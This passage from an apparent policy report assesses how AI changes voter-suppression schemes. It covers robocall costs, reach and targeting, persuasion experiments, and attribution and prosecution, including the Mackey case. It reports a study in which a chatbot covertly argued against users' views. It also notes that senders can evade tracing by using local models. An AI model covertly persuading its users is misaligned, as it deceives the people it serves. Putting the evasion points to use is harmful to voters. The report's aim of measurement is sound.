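Kramer was not such a person, as he had decades of experience and claimed he could place 15.4 million calls a day. But he didn't make the recording himself. He paid someone who knew the software, and that person later exposed him publicly. A tool that the sender can easily use alone therefore also removes a witness. It wouldn't have hidden Kramer from investigators, because the calling company's records already identified him.

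To find out whether skill is the obstacle, an assessor should list everything a newcomer would have to do and mark which tasks AI can take over. For a robocall like the one in New Hampshire, AI could write and record the message, but the newcomer would still need a list of numbers and a company willing to place the calls. McGee, who jammed Democratic phone lines in New Hampshire in 2002, had money and a plan but struggled to find such a company, and a better recording wouldn't have helped him. If getting the numbers and finding a company still stop most newcomers, easy voice cloning will add few new schemes.

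### Prices and agents in 2026

The fall in AI prices since 2024 has made almost no difference to the cost of recorded robocalls. The software for Carpenter's recording cost only $1. Cutting that to one cent would save 99 cents, enough for about 85 more calls at the price Wohl and Burkman paid. Anyone assessing a recorded robocall in 2026 can treat the voice as free and focus on finding out what delivery costs. The price of AI still matters for live conversation, where the sender pays for every minute.

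AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, could matter more because they can do the office work around the message, such as organising a list, comparing suppliers and tracking results. The prices in the court records leave out this work because the operatives did it themselves. If Wohl and Burkman together spent 20 hours on their scheme, and their time was worth $50 an hour, the true cost would be $2,250 rather than $1,250. If AI could replace both the actress and all of their own work, the replaceable share would rise from 20 to 56 per cent, and the limit from 1.25 to 2.25.

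This higher limit applies only if the sender can turn the saved time into money for calls. Many can't, because an operative who saves 20 hours doesn't necessarily have another $1,000 for the dialling company, but they could use the time to run a second scheme. Agents may therefore increase the number of schemes more than the size of each one, and the assessor should record the change in the number of schemes. Counting the saved hours as both extra calls and extra schemes would overstate the effect.

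Delivery remains a separate cost. An AI agent can fill in a calling company's order form, but the company still charges for the calls, and a carrier can refuse them. An assessor should therefore record the operatives' working hours and the delivery bill separately, and apply AI savings only to tasks that the sender could have handed over to AI.

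## Measuring the change in reach and targeting

AI does little to lower the price of delivering a message, but it might make each message more effective. People often call this "targeting at scale", a phrase that covers three changes: sending more messages, choosing recipients better, and fitting the content to each recipient. A sender can do any one of these without the others. For example, the Maryland calls of 2010 played the same recording to everyone on a well-chosen list, while a chatbot could hold a different conversation with each person on a list that was badly chosen.

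The three changes also affect the calculation of lost votes differently. Sending more messages can raise reach. Choosing recipients better mainly changes whose votes are lost, though it can also raise the turnout effect if the new recipients are more likely to believe the lie. Tailoring the content changes only the turnout effect.

### Sending more messages

People could send many messages without AI, as the Maryland calls showed. AI can produce more recordings and texts, but a message adds to reach only if a calling company accepts the order, a carrier or platform delivers it, and somebody answers or reads it. A failure at any of these steps mostly stops human and AI recordings alike, as the FCC's threatened block on Lingo's calls would have.

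Extra messages also tend to reach the same people again. Suppose a sender has a fixed list and each message reaches a random 60 per cent of it. A second message raises the share reached at least once to 84 per cent, and a third raises it to 94 per cent. Tripling the messages has increased reach by only 56 per cent. The assessor should therefore count distinct people reached and check how that number grows as the sender adds messages. If the supply of messages was limiting the scheme, doubling the messages should nearly double reach, but reach will grow much less if the limit was attention or the length of the list.

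### Was supply ever the bottleneck?

Simon and Altay expect voters' limited attention to restrict the effect of AI-made misinformation. It can have an effect only if people see it, they argue, and voters already get more messages during a campaign than they can take in. False content was also easy to make before AI, since a real photograph with a misleading caption is often enough. Much of it goes unnoticed, and most people who read it sought it out because it fits their views. A larger supply would matter only if existing misinformation left some demand unmet, and Simon and Altay see little reason to think it does.

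The point about attention applies fully to voter suppression, but the point about demand is weaker here because nobody goes looking for a false polling date. The sender pushes it to people by phone, text or leaflet, often in the name of someone they trust. Simon and Altay also say that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. The New Hampshire robocall imitated the president's voice, but senders can also use someone's authority by forging a letterhead or faking a caller ID, and neither requires AI.

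Some researchers think the sceptics rely too much on 2024, a year without AI catastrophes. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking that absence for stability. Supply may also have been short in several specific places.

Minority languages are probably the best example. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact where little other information circulates, and a community with few news sources in its own language is in roughly that position. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the head of Convos, a company that runs chatbots for campaigns, says its bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. Corrections may also take longer to reach people there. But even without AI, a scheme needed only one bilingual accomplice to translate a leaflet.

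The case is weaker for private channels. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that campaigns in India and Brazil use messaging apps such as WhatsApp heavily. A false notice in a family chat competes with fewer other messages than one on a public feed, and officials are less likely to see it. But a text generator doesn't give the sender the phone numbers or group membership needed to send it.

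AI can also make a notice look official by adding local detail, such as the name of the school where people vote. But polling places are public information, and an ordinary mail merge can insert the right one for each address.

Automated accounts can publish far more posts than a human team, but those posts compete for the same readers, so the assessor should count views by real people rather than posts. Conversational agents are different because they replace staff, who were always scarce, so a real shortage of supply is most plausible here.

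### Choosing recipients

Senders in the earlier schemes had workable ways to choose recipients without AI, such as old client lists, zip codes and Facebook's interest categories. Even Kramer, who used an AI voice, relied on an ordinary voter file.

AI could combine several sources of data to predict who is most likely to believe a message. But campaigns used statistical models to predict voters' behaviour before generative AI, so an assessor shouldn't credit all such predictions to it. Prediction is also limited by the data. Simon and Altay point out that voter records are often incomplete, noisy or out of date, and that psychological data are even harder to get. They also cite research showing that campaigns around the world spend most of their targeted advertising money on ads that use a single criterion, such as gender. If campaigns leave most of the existing tools unused, better tools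 may not change much. A newcomer who can't handle a voter file has more to gain, because an AI agent could sort it for them.

The basic measure is the match, the share of recipients who belong to the group the sender wanted to reach. For a given number of recipients, better selection has a simple limit:

**largest possible growth in intended recipients = 1 ÷ current match**

Suppose a sender wants to keep one candidate's supporters at home. If 60 per cent of the people on the sender's list support that candidate, a perfectly selected list of the same size would reach at most 67 per cent more of those supporters. If 90 per cent already do, it would reach at most 11 per cent more.

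Better selection of targets can greatly increase a scheme's effect on the election result even if the number of lost votes stays the same. Suppose a scheme keeps 100 people from voting, of whom 60 would have voted for candidate A and 40 for candidate B. Candidate A's net loss is 20 votes. If better selection raises A's share of the lost votes to 80 per cent, the net loss rises to 60, though the scheme still suppresses 100 votes. An assessor should report both the number of lost votes and the net loss.

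An assessor can calculate the match afterwards by comparing the phone numbers in the call logs with the voter file. To find what AI added, the assessor needs to compare that match with the one the same sender could have got from a party list or a few zip codes. The group's share of the whole population is the wrong comparison, since hardly anyone chose recipients at random even before AI.

### Fitting the message to the recipient

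A sender without AI could already print a different leaflet for each neighbourhood, insert a name and address automatically, or hire callers who changed their pitch as they talked. AI makes it possible to write a separate argument for every person and to answer whatever they say. The evidence for the ability to answer people is much better than the evidence for the ability to tailor arguments to them.

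Personalised messages have mostly done no better than generic ones. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but tailoring them to a particular reader did not make them significantly more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 language models. The conversations moved their views by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This was 41 to 52 per cent more than static messages achieved, depending on the model. Including more facts made the models more persuasive, but adapting to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect.

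The benefit of tailoring may depend on the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which opinions on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) moved whether the researchers chose the message at random or picked the best one. An attitude on immigration clearly shifted only when they matched the message to the person. The assessor therefore needs evidence that tailoring helps for the kind of message in question.

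Simon and Altay explain that studies asking people to rate how persuasive a message seems find much larger benefits from tailoring than studies measuring whether people's views changed. Those ratings shouldn't be used to estimate turnout.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

If conversation is what makes AI persuasive, AI should be compared with people who can also converse. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had weeks of notice, paid research time and cash prizes for doing well.

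| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, which wasn't a statistically significant gain, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

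The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Much of the advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are accurate.

Phone calls and text messages leave little room for 300-word replies, so AI would probably be no more persuasive in them than a very good human. But a voter suppression scheme can't usually hire a champion debater. The slowed-down AI was still roughly twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers, who are a more realistic comparison for a small operation.

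The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. But giving away a few pence of a bonus costs people very little, and many voters would think harder about giving up their vote.

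Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. But a suppression message only has to work until the polls close, so this decline is less reassuring for elections than it sounds.

Other experiments find recent models persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models with 19,145 participants and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Effects on votes for well-known candidates may be smaller than effects on policy views. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards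 Kamala Harris.

### What happens when people don't have to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues studied how an AI could affect people who were using a chatbot for other things. They built their own chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

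Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Low reach is part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a topic related to jobs and money, because they expected it to come up often, and after five weeks they added a news story and conversation starters to encourage discussion of it. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of that group never saw it mentioned.

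But covert persuasion was also weak when it did reach people. Its estimated effect on those who received it was 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The chatbot's remarks about basic income were made in passing, with a median of 54 words per conversation, so they were not much like a sustained argument.

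The comparison is somewhat biased against the covert chatbot, because participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after a covert one. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large. That was still less than a third of the open effect, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

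The experiment also involved an unusual kind of sender, since it shows what a company might do to users of its own chatbot. A consultant with a list of phone numbers doesn't have that access. The 1-point change in opinion matches the working value of 1 point for the turnout effect only by coincidence.

Assessors can borrow the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use the same two steps to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Simon reports their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They also found traditional methods much easier to scale. A chatbot may therefore be the cheaper way to persuade a thousand people, even if a campaign can't find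 a million who will talk to it.

### Why persuasion results transfer poorly to a false polling date

Persuasion experiments mostly measure attitudes, and someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 50 points may not act differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. In that research, the fact-filled conversations that changed attitudes most were less effective at getting people to take political action.

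The participants were also paid for their attention, whereas a voter can delete an unexpected text. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have no choice about being exposed to it.

Changing someone's mind about immigration means overcoming opinions they may have held for years, whereas a false polling date needs no argument and has to be believed only once. One sentence that seems to come from the election office might work as well as a long conversation, so AI's ability to produce dozens of claims may add nothing. But a voter can check a date on an official website in seconds, and no such website can settle whether immigration is too high. Persuasion experiments could therefore either overstate or understate what AI adds to lies about when to vote.

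They are more relevant to messages that discourage people from voting, such as calls for a boycott or claims that the race is already over, because these do work by persuasion. Even here, an assessor should use the ratio between the effects rather than their size in points. If a conversation is about 1.5 times as persuasive as a static message, the assessor could reasonably assume a turnout effect of 1.5 points instead of 1 for people who have the conversation. That is a scenario to test, since nobody has shown that turnout responds in the same proportion as attitudes.

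A better experiment would use true information, so that it wouldn't keep anyone from voting. Researchers could tell people about a little-known voting arrangement, such as extended early voting hours, through a generic text, a tailored text or a conversation, and measure who believes it and acts on it. People may accept true information more readily than false, but the comparison between formats would still be useful.

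### What voter chatbots achieved in 2026

Lawful campaigns have already used AI to text voters who didn't ask to hear from it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used chatbots before the November midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

The clearest figures come from Wisconsin. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate used a chatbot to text voters the group had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent.

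Vector Political, a firm that runs similar chatbots, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, which would be 0.5 to 2 per cent of everyone contacted. It also said that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. The two statements are consistent if the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. These are a vendor's own figures, but they are close to the Wisconsin result.

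Such low response rates limit what conversation can add to a deceptive scheme. Suppose 100,000 people receive a false text that lowers turnout by 1 percentage point, so 1,000 fewer people vote. If 1 per cent reply and the chatbot keeps a tenth of them from voting, it stops 100 people, 10 of whom would have stayed home because of the text alone. The chatbot therefore increases the number of lost votes by 90, or 9 per cent. Even if it kept all 1,000 people who replied from voting, it would not quite double the harm.

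If 10 per cent reply, however, the chatbot could double the harm by keeping 11 per cent of those who reply from voting. The reply rate therefore matters more than small differences in persuasiveness. The campaign figures can't show whether a worrying message that appears to come from an election office would get more replies than a campaign advertisement, or whether people would just search for the answer.

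A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. So the conversational AI added nothing for the roughly 99 per cent of people in Wisconsin who never responded. It did save staff time. If a volunteer had spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 people who responded, the group would have needed about 1,700 hours of work, which a well-staffed party could manage but a lone operative couldn't.

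Voters are also getting more political texts. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes received five a day and couldn't tell who had sent them. That volume supports the argument that attention is scarce, and her uncertainty about the senders suggests that an impostor wouldn't stand out.

Voter chatbots can also mislead people by accident. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that they may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A campaign bot that gives the wrong polling date could keep people from voting, but an unintended error isn't a deceptive election practice, so the assessor should record it separately.

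### A checklist for reach and targeting

Tailoring may also slow down correction. Thousands of people heard the same recording in New Hampshire, and news organisations were reporting it by the next morning. If everyone had received a different message, officials might have taken longer to realise that the complaints were connected. Once they knew, correcting a false date would have been no harder, because the true date is the same for everyone. Correcting false polling places would be more difficult, since the right one depends on the voter's address.

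Delaying a correction can reduce turnout as much as making the false message more convincing. Suppose 2 per cent of recipients would have voted but believe the lie. If a correction reaches half of them in time, turnout among recipients falls by 1 point. If it arrives later and reaches only a fifth, turnout falls by 1.6 points.

| Measure | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered reach | The number of different people who heard, opened or saw the message | The number the same sender could have reached with human-made content and the same budget |
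| Match to the intended group | The share of recipients who belong to the group the sender wanted | The match from an ordinary voter file, party list or set of zip codes |
| Gain over a generic message | The difference in belief or action between people randomly given a tailored message and a generic one | A generic message written by a competent person |
| Speed of correction | Hours from the first message to the first complaint and the first public correction, and the share of recipients who saw the correction before voting | The same figures for schemes that sent everyone one message |

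All four measurements should come from the same scheme where possible, because improving one, such as the match, can worsen another, such as reach.

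## Measuring the change in attribution and prosecution

Officials can correct a false polling date without knowing who sent it, and they usually have to. In New Hampshire, investigators learned Kramer's name only after the primary. So if AI makes senders harder to trace, the delay will rarely lead to more lost votes in the same election. The harm would come in later elections, if people start more schemes because they expect to stay anonymous.

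Attribution means identifying who is behind a scheme, with enough evidence to act on. An assessor needs to know whether AI makes this harder, and whether it makes senders harder to hold liable once they are identified.

### How investigators have found senders

Past investigations have relied on call records, payments, vendors, account data and insiders. AI affects some of these much more than others.

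| Evidence | Past example | What changes if the sender uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Call records | Carriers traced the 2024 New Hampshire calls back to their source | Nothing |
| Payments | Burkman's firm paid a dialling company $1,000 | The payment for a voice may disappear, but the payment for calls remains |
| Vendors | A calling company's sister firm named Kramer as the client | AI can replace voice actors and translators, but not calling companies |
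| Account data | Prosecutors used private Twitter messages against Douglass Mackey | A hosted AI model adds another account to search; a model on the sender's own computer doesn't |
| Insiders | The magician who made the Biden recording went to the press | There are fewer insiders if AI does their work |

A synthetic voice hides the speaker but not the payment or the carrier. This gives the sender limited protection, because investigators in the documented telephone cases aren't known to have identified anyone by voice. Company records led investigators to Kramer, and would have done so just as well if an actor had made the recording.

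Content is a poor guide to who made it. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center asked chatbots whether fake election images were authentic, and most got it wrong, even for images they had generated. The chatbots failed again after a California law began requiring AI companies to attach data about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools. Those tools may do better, since the researchers were testing only chatbots. But even a perfect tool would identify the software rather than the person using it. It would mainly help an investigator learn which company to ask for records.

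### What prosecutors and plaintiffs have to prove

Once investigators identify the sender, liability depends on which law applies. If the sender worked alone with AI, it depends most on whether that law requires an agreement between people.

| Law | Agreement needed? | What else must be proved | Does it cover one person sending a false polling date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 241 (criminal) | Yes | An aim to injure or intimidate people exercising a federal right | No |
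| Ku Klux Klan Act (civil) | Yes | Force, intimidation or threats against supporters of a federal candidate, or injury to them for that support | No |
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | No | Intimidation, threats or coercion, or an attempt at them | Unclear |
| State deception laws such as Minnesota's | No | A knowing falsehood about voting, with intent to prevent it | Yes |
| Federal rules on artificial voices | No | A call with an artificial or recorded voice to a mobile phone without consent | Only if sent as such a call |
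| Canada Elections Act | No | Wilfully preventing someone from voting, or trying to | Yes |

Federal prosecutors used section 241, a conspiracy law, against Mackey. Courthouse News' *Lack of evidence dooms far-right influencer's election interference conviction* (2025) calls section 241 the Ku Klux Klan Act, but that name belongs to a different conspiracy law, from 1871, that allows victims to sue.

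Section 11(b) is broader in that a single person can violate it, but narrower in that it requires intimidation, threats or coercion. Wohl and Burkman's call was easy to treat as intimidation because it warned people about the police and debt collectors, but a false polling date threatens nobody. The civil judgment against Kramer does little to settle whether such a lie violates Section 11(b), since he never contested the allegations. A separate federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 594, also covers people who act alone, but it has the same requirement.

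State deception laws fit the conduct best. Their difficult requirement is proof of what the sender knew and intended.

The telephone rules apply regardless of whether a message is true or why someone sent it. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under these rules. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, from the Brennan Center (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), points out a gap in the rules, which allow political robocalls to landlines without prior consent under certain conditions. It also urges the FCC to finish the work it began in August 2024 on stricter consent rules for AI calls.

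The judge who convicted Michael Sona over the Guelph calls thought he probably hadn't acted alone. But because the Canadian offence didn't require an agreement, the prosecution didn't have to identify anyone else or prove what they had agreed.

### United States v. Mackey

American prosecutors had to prove an agreement in their case against Douglass Mackey, and they eventually lost the conviction because of that requirement (*United States v. Mackey*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2025).

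Mackey posted about politics under a pseudonym and had 51,000 Twitter followers by September 2016. He belonged to private message groups where Donald Trump's supporters shared memes (captioned images) and discussed how to spread them. On 29 and 30 October, members of one group, the War Room, posted 12 messages about memes that falsely told people they could vote by text message or social media post. They wanted to mislead Hillary Clinton's supporters without fooling Trump's.

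On 1 and 2 November, Mackey tweeted two vote-by-text memes, one of them in Spanish, and retweeted a third. A Twitter user reported the first within an hour. Twitter initially decided that the meme broke no rules, but suspended Mackey's account on 2 November after news organisations covered the story.

The Clinton campaign had already seen similar memes on 4chan, a public message board, and on 29 October it contacted the company that provided its text-messaging software. By 2 November, people who texted the number in the memes were getting an automatic reply that the advertisement had nothing to do with the campaign. About 5,000 people texted the number, and 98 per cent of them received this reply, leaving about 100 who didn't. Some of the 5,000 may have been joking or curious, and other accounts were spreading memes with the same number, so neither figure is a count of people Mackey misled.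 Prosecutors offered no evidence that his tweets had tricked anyone into failing to vote properly.

Federal prosecutors charged Mackey under section 241 in January 2021, more than four years after the tweets. Another War Room member, known as Microchip, pleaded guilty and testified at Mackey's trial in March 2023 that the members had "kind of like a silent agreement". Mackey said he had never seen the relevant messages, had found the memes on 4chan, and wanted to annoy the media and the Clinton campaign. The jurors told the judge they couldn't agree. She instructed them to keep trying, and on 31 March they found Mackey guilty. He was sentenced to seven months in prison.

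In July 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. Both sides accepted that Mackey had posted the memes and that doing so on his own was not a crime under section 241. Prosecutors therefore needed to prove that he had knowingly joined a plan, and the judges found too little evidence that he had even seen one:

- The 12 messages appeared in two short bursts in a group that received over 600 messages a day.
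- Mackey had posted nothing in the War Room for two weeks and belonged to dozens of other groups.
- Prosecutors didn't dispute that he had downloaded his two memes from 4chan.
- They told the jury that the retweet showed two War Room members working together, but the woman he retweeted had not yet joined.

The judges accepted that a jury could reasonably infer that a group member who posted nothing had joined the group's plan if, for example, the group planned a terrorist attack and the member then took part in it. Memes precisely similar to the War Room's would also have been some evidence against Mackey, but his differed in significant ways, and similar ones were easy to find elsewhere.

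The court left open whether section 241 covers deception at all. Courthouse News reported that Mackey's lawyer had argued that Congress wrote the statute to deal with physical coercion, and that courts had later extended it to ballot tampering, but that deception was different. Prosecutors who use section 241 against false voting information can expect to face the same argument.

### When one person does the work of several

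The members of Mackey's message groups suggested improvements to each other's memes and discussed when to post them. Someone with a chatbot can now get similar help without telling another person. Section 241 requires "two or more persons" and software isn't a person, so AI could increase the number of schemes the statute doesn't cover.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit gave several reasons why Congress might have limited the law to conspiracies, including that a group can achieve more complex ends than a single criminal. That reason becomes weaker if AI gives one person the abilities of a group.

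The gap existed before generative AI. Prosecutors couldn't prove that Mackey had accomplices, and he didn't need a designer because strangers had posted finished memes on a public message board. AI adds to the problem only when a person couldn't have assembled the scheme from existing material. It also can't easily replace an audience like Mackey's 51,000 followers.

Laws that require no agreement also cover much of what section 241 misses. Kramer is a good test of this because the magician who made his recording didn't know its purpose. None of the cases against Kramer required proof of a conspiracy, and despite his acquittal, he was fined and had a civil judgment entered against him.

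The remaining gap is narrower: someone acting alone who posts a false polling date online, without making a threat, in a state with no specific law against it. Neither conspiracy law applies without an agreement. Section 11(b) may not apply without a threat, and the telephone rules don't cover social media posts. Most states have no law that explicitly covers false voting information, although prosecutors may be able to use more general laws, as Ohio did with telecommunications fraud. The U.S. Senate bill on deceptive practices would close the gap for posts made in the 60 days before a federal election.

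An assessor should record how many people knew the purpose of each scheme. If AI replaces accomplices, schemes that use it should involve fewer such people than similar schemes that don't.

A scheme with fewer accomplices also has fewer potential witnesses, though a witness doesn't always help much. Microchip pleaded guilty and testified, but the appeals court found his testimony of little use in proving Mackey's role because the two had never met.

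### What AI companies' records can reveal

A sender who replaces accomplices with a chatbot that runs on a company's servers may leave better evidence than the accomplices would have. Mackey could plausibly say that he had missed 12 messages in a busy group, but it would be much harder for him to say that about requests he had typed himself. Records of those requests can't prove an agreement with another person, but they could help prove knowledge and intent, which state deception laws require.

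OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows what a company can learn from its users' accounts. OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports described campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia, including a fake think tank in Latin America whose researchers apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught.

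*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian and Iranian groups both hid their locations with VPNs. OpenAI found signs of a link between the Russian operation and an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but did not attribute the operation to a specific group. It couldn't name the Iranian operators, who seemed to be running a campaign for hire. The Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, the earliest in July 2025, so they had been active for over a year when OpenAI exposed them.

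An assessor should therefore code the Iranian case as detected but not attributed. The assessor should also check the operators' own reports, because the Russians took credit for events they hadn't caused. These cases are useful mainly as evidence of how well a company can trace people who use its models, since neither operation was a voter suppression scheme.

Using AI can expose one part of an operation while hiding another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's models hadn't written the site, and some of its text seemed to have been machine-translated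 by a Slavic-language speaker. A better translation would have removed that clue. Linvill makes a similar point about the Iranians, whose AI-assisted articles read well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Foreign operators may therefore gain more anonymity from AI than a domestic consultant would.

One company's records may also cover only part of a scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. The company's October 2025 report describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

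If the sender runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no AI company has a record of what they asked. The computer may still hold evidence, but investigators need a suspect before they can search it. Careful senders have a good reason to choose such models, so the operations AI companies report probably overrepresent careless senders. The reports also can't show what share of operations the companies catch, because nobody knows how many they miss.

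### Election-deepfake laws in the courts

Several states have passed laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. The laws that courts have recently considered mainly concern false depictions of candidates. Such a law might cover an imitation of President Biden, but not an anonymous synthetic voice that gives the wrong polling date.

California's AB 2839 was one of the broadest of these laws. It covered deceptive digital content that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and it let anyone who received such content sue. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. But he found that the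 law restricted far more speech than necessary and treated viewpoints differently, since it banned deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that helped.

Mendez suggested that California could instead limit the law to demonstrably false statements about matters such as the time, date, place or manner of voting. The suggestion was not a ruling, but it indicates that deception laws like Minnesota's are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than broad deepfake laws.

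The same judge also struck down AB 2655, which would have made social media platforms remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, and gave no opinion on free speech, as Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* explains. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by HLLI, the legal group that represents one of the challengers.

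Other states' laws also faced challenges in September 2026:

- **Montana** prohibits using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position in campaign ads. A federal judge stopped officials from enforcing this against a former legislator and a political committee, as Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports. The judge found that the restrictions probably violate the First Amendment, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*. The order protects only those who sued.
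- **Minnesota** has a deepfake law that is separate from its deception statute. Its attorney general asked a judge to dismiss a challenge by X Corp., arguing that the company faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

These rulings can distort a count of prosecutions. If a court blocks a state's law, the number of cases under it will fall to zero even if people are running more schemes. Assessors should therefore record which laws officials could enforce at the time of each scheme.

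### Three measures, and why small numbers can't show a trend

Three measures cover most of what an assessor needs:

- **Share attributed:** the number of schemes with an identified sender, divided by all recorded schemes.
- **Days to attribution:** the time from the first message until investigators, reporters or anyone else had enough evidence to name a sender.
- **Share ending in liability:** the number of schemes that led to a conviction, civil judgment, fine or binding settlement that still stands, divided by all recorded schemes.

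The last measure combines two steps:

**share ending in liability = share attributed × share of attributed schemes that end in liability**

Suppose investigators identify the senders of 60 per cent of schemes, and half of those schemes end in liability. Then 30 per cent of all schemes end in liability. If AI lowers the share of schemes whose senders are identified to 40 per cent, but chatbot records raise the share of those that end in liability to 75 per cent, the overall share is still 30 per cent. An assessor who looked only at the overall share would miss both changes.

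| Scheme | Days to attribution | Liability that still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 2010 | At most 8 | Yes |
| Mackey, 2016 | At most 1,543 | No |
| Wohl and Burkman, 2020 | 0 | Yes |
| New Hampshire, 2024 (AI voice) | 17 | Yes, but no conviction |

The figure for Mackey is the time until prosecutors charged him, and they must have known his name before then. The table also leaves out schemes whose senders were never identified, so it can't be used to measure the share of schemes that were attributed.

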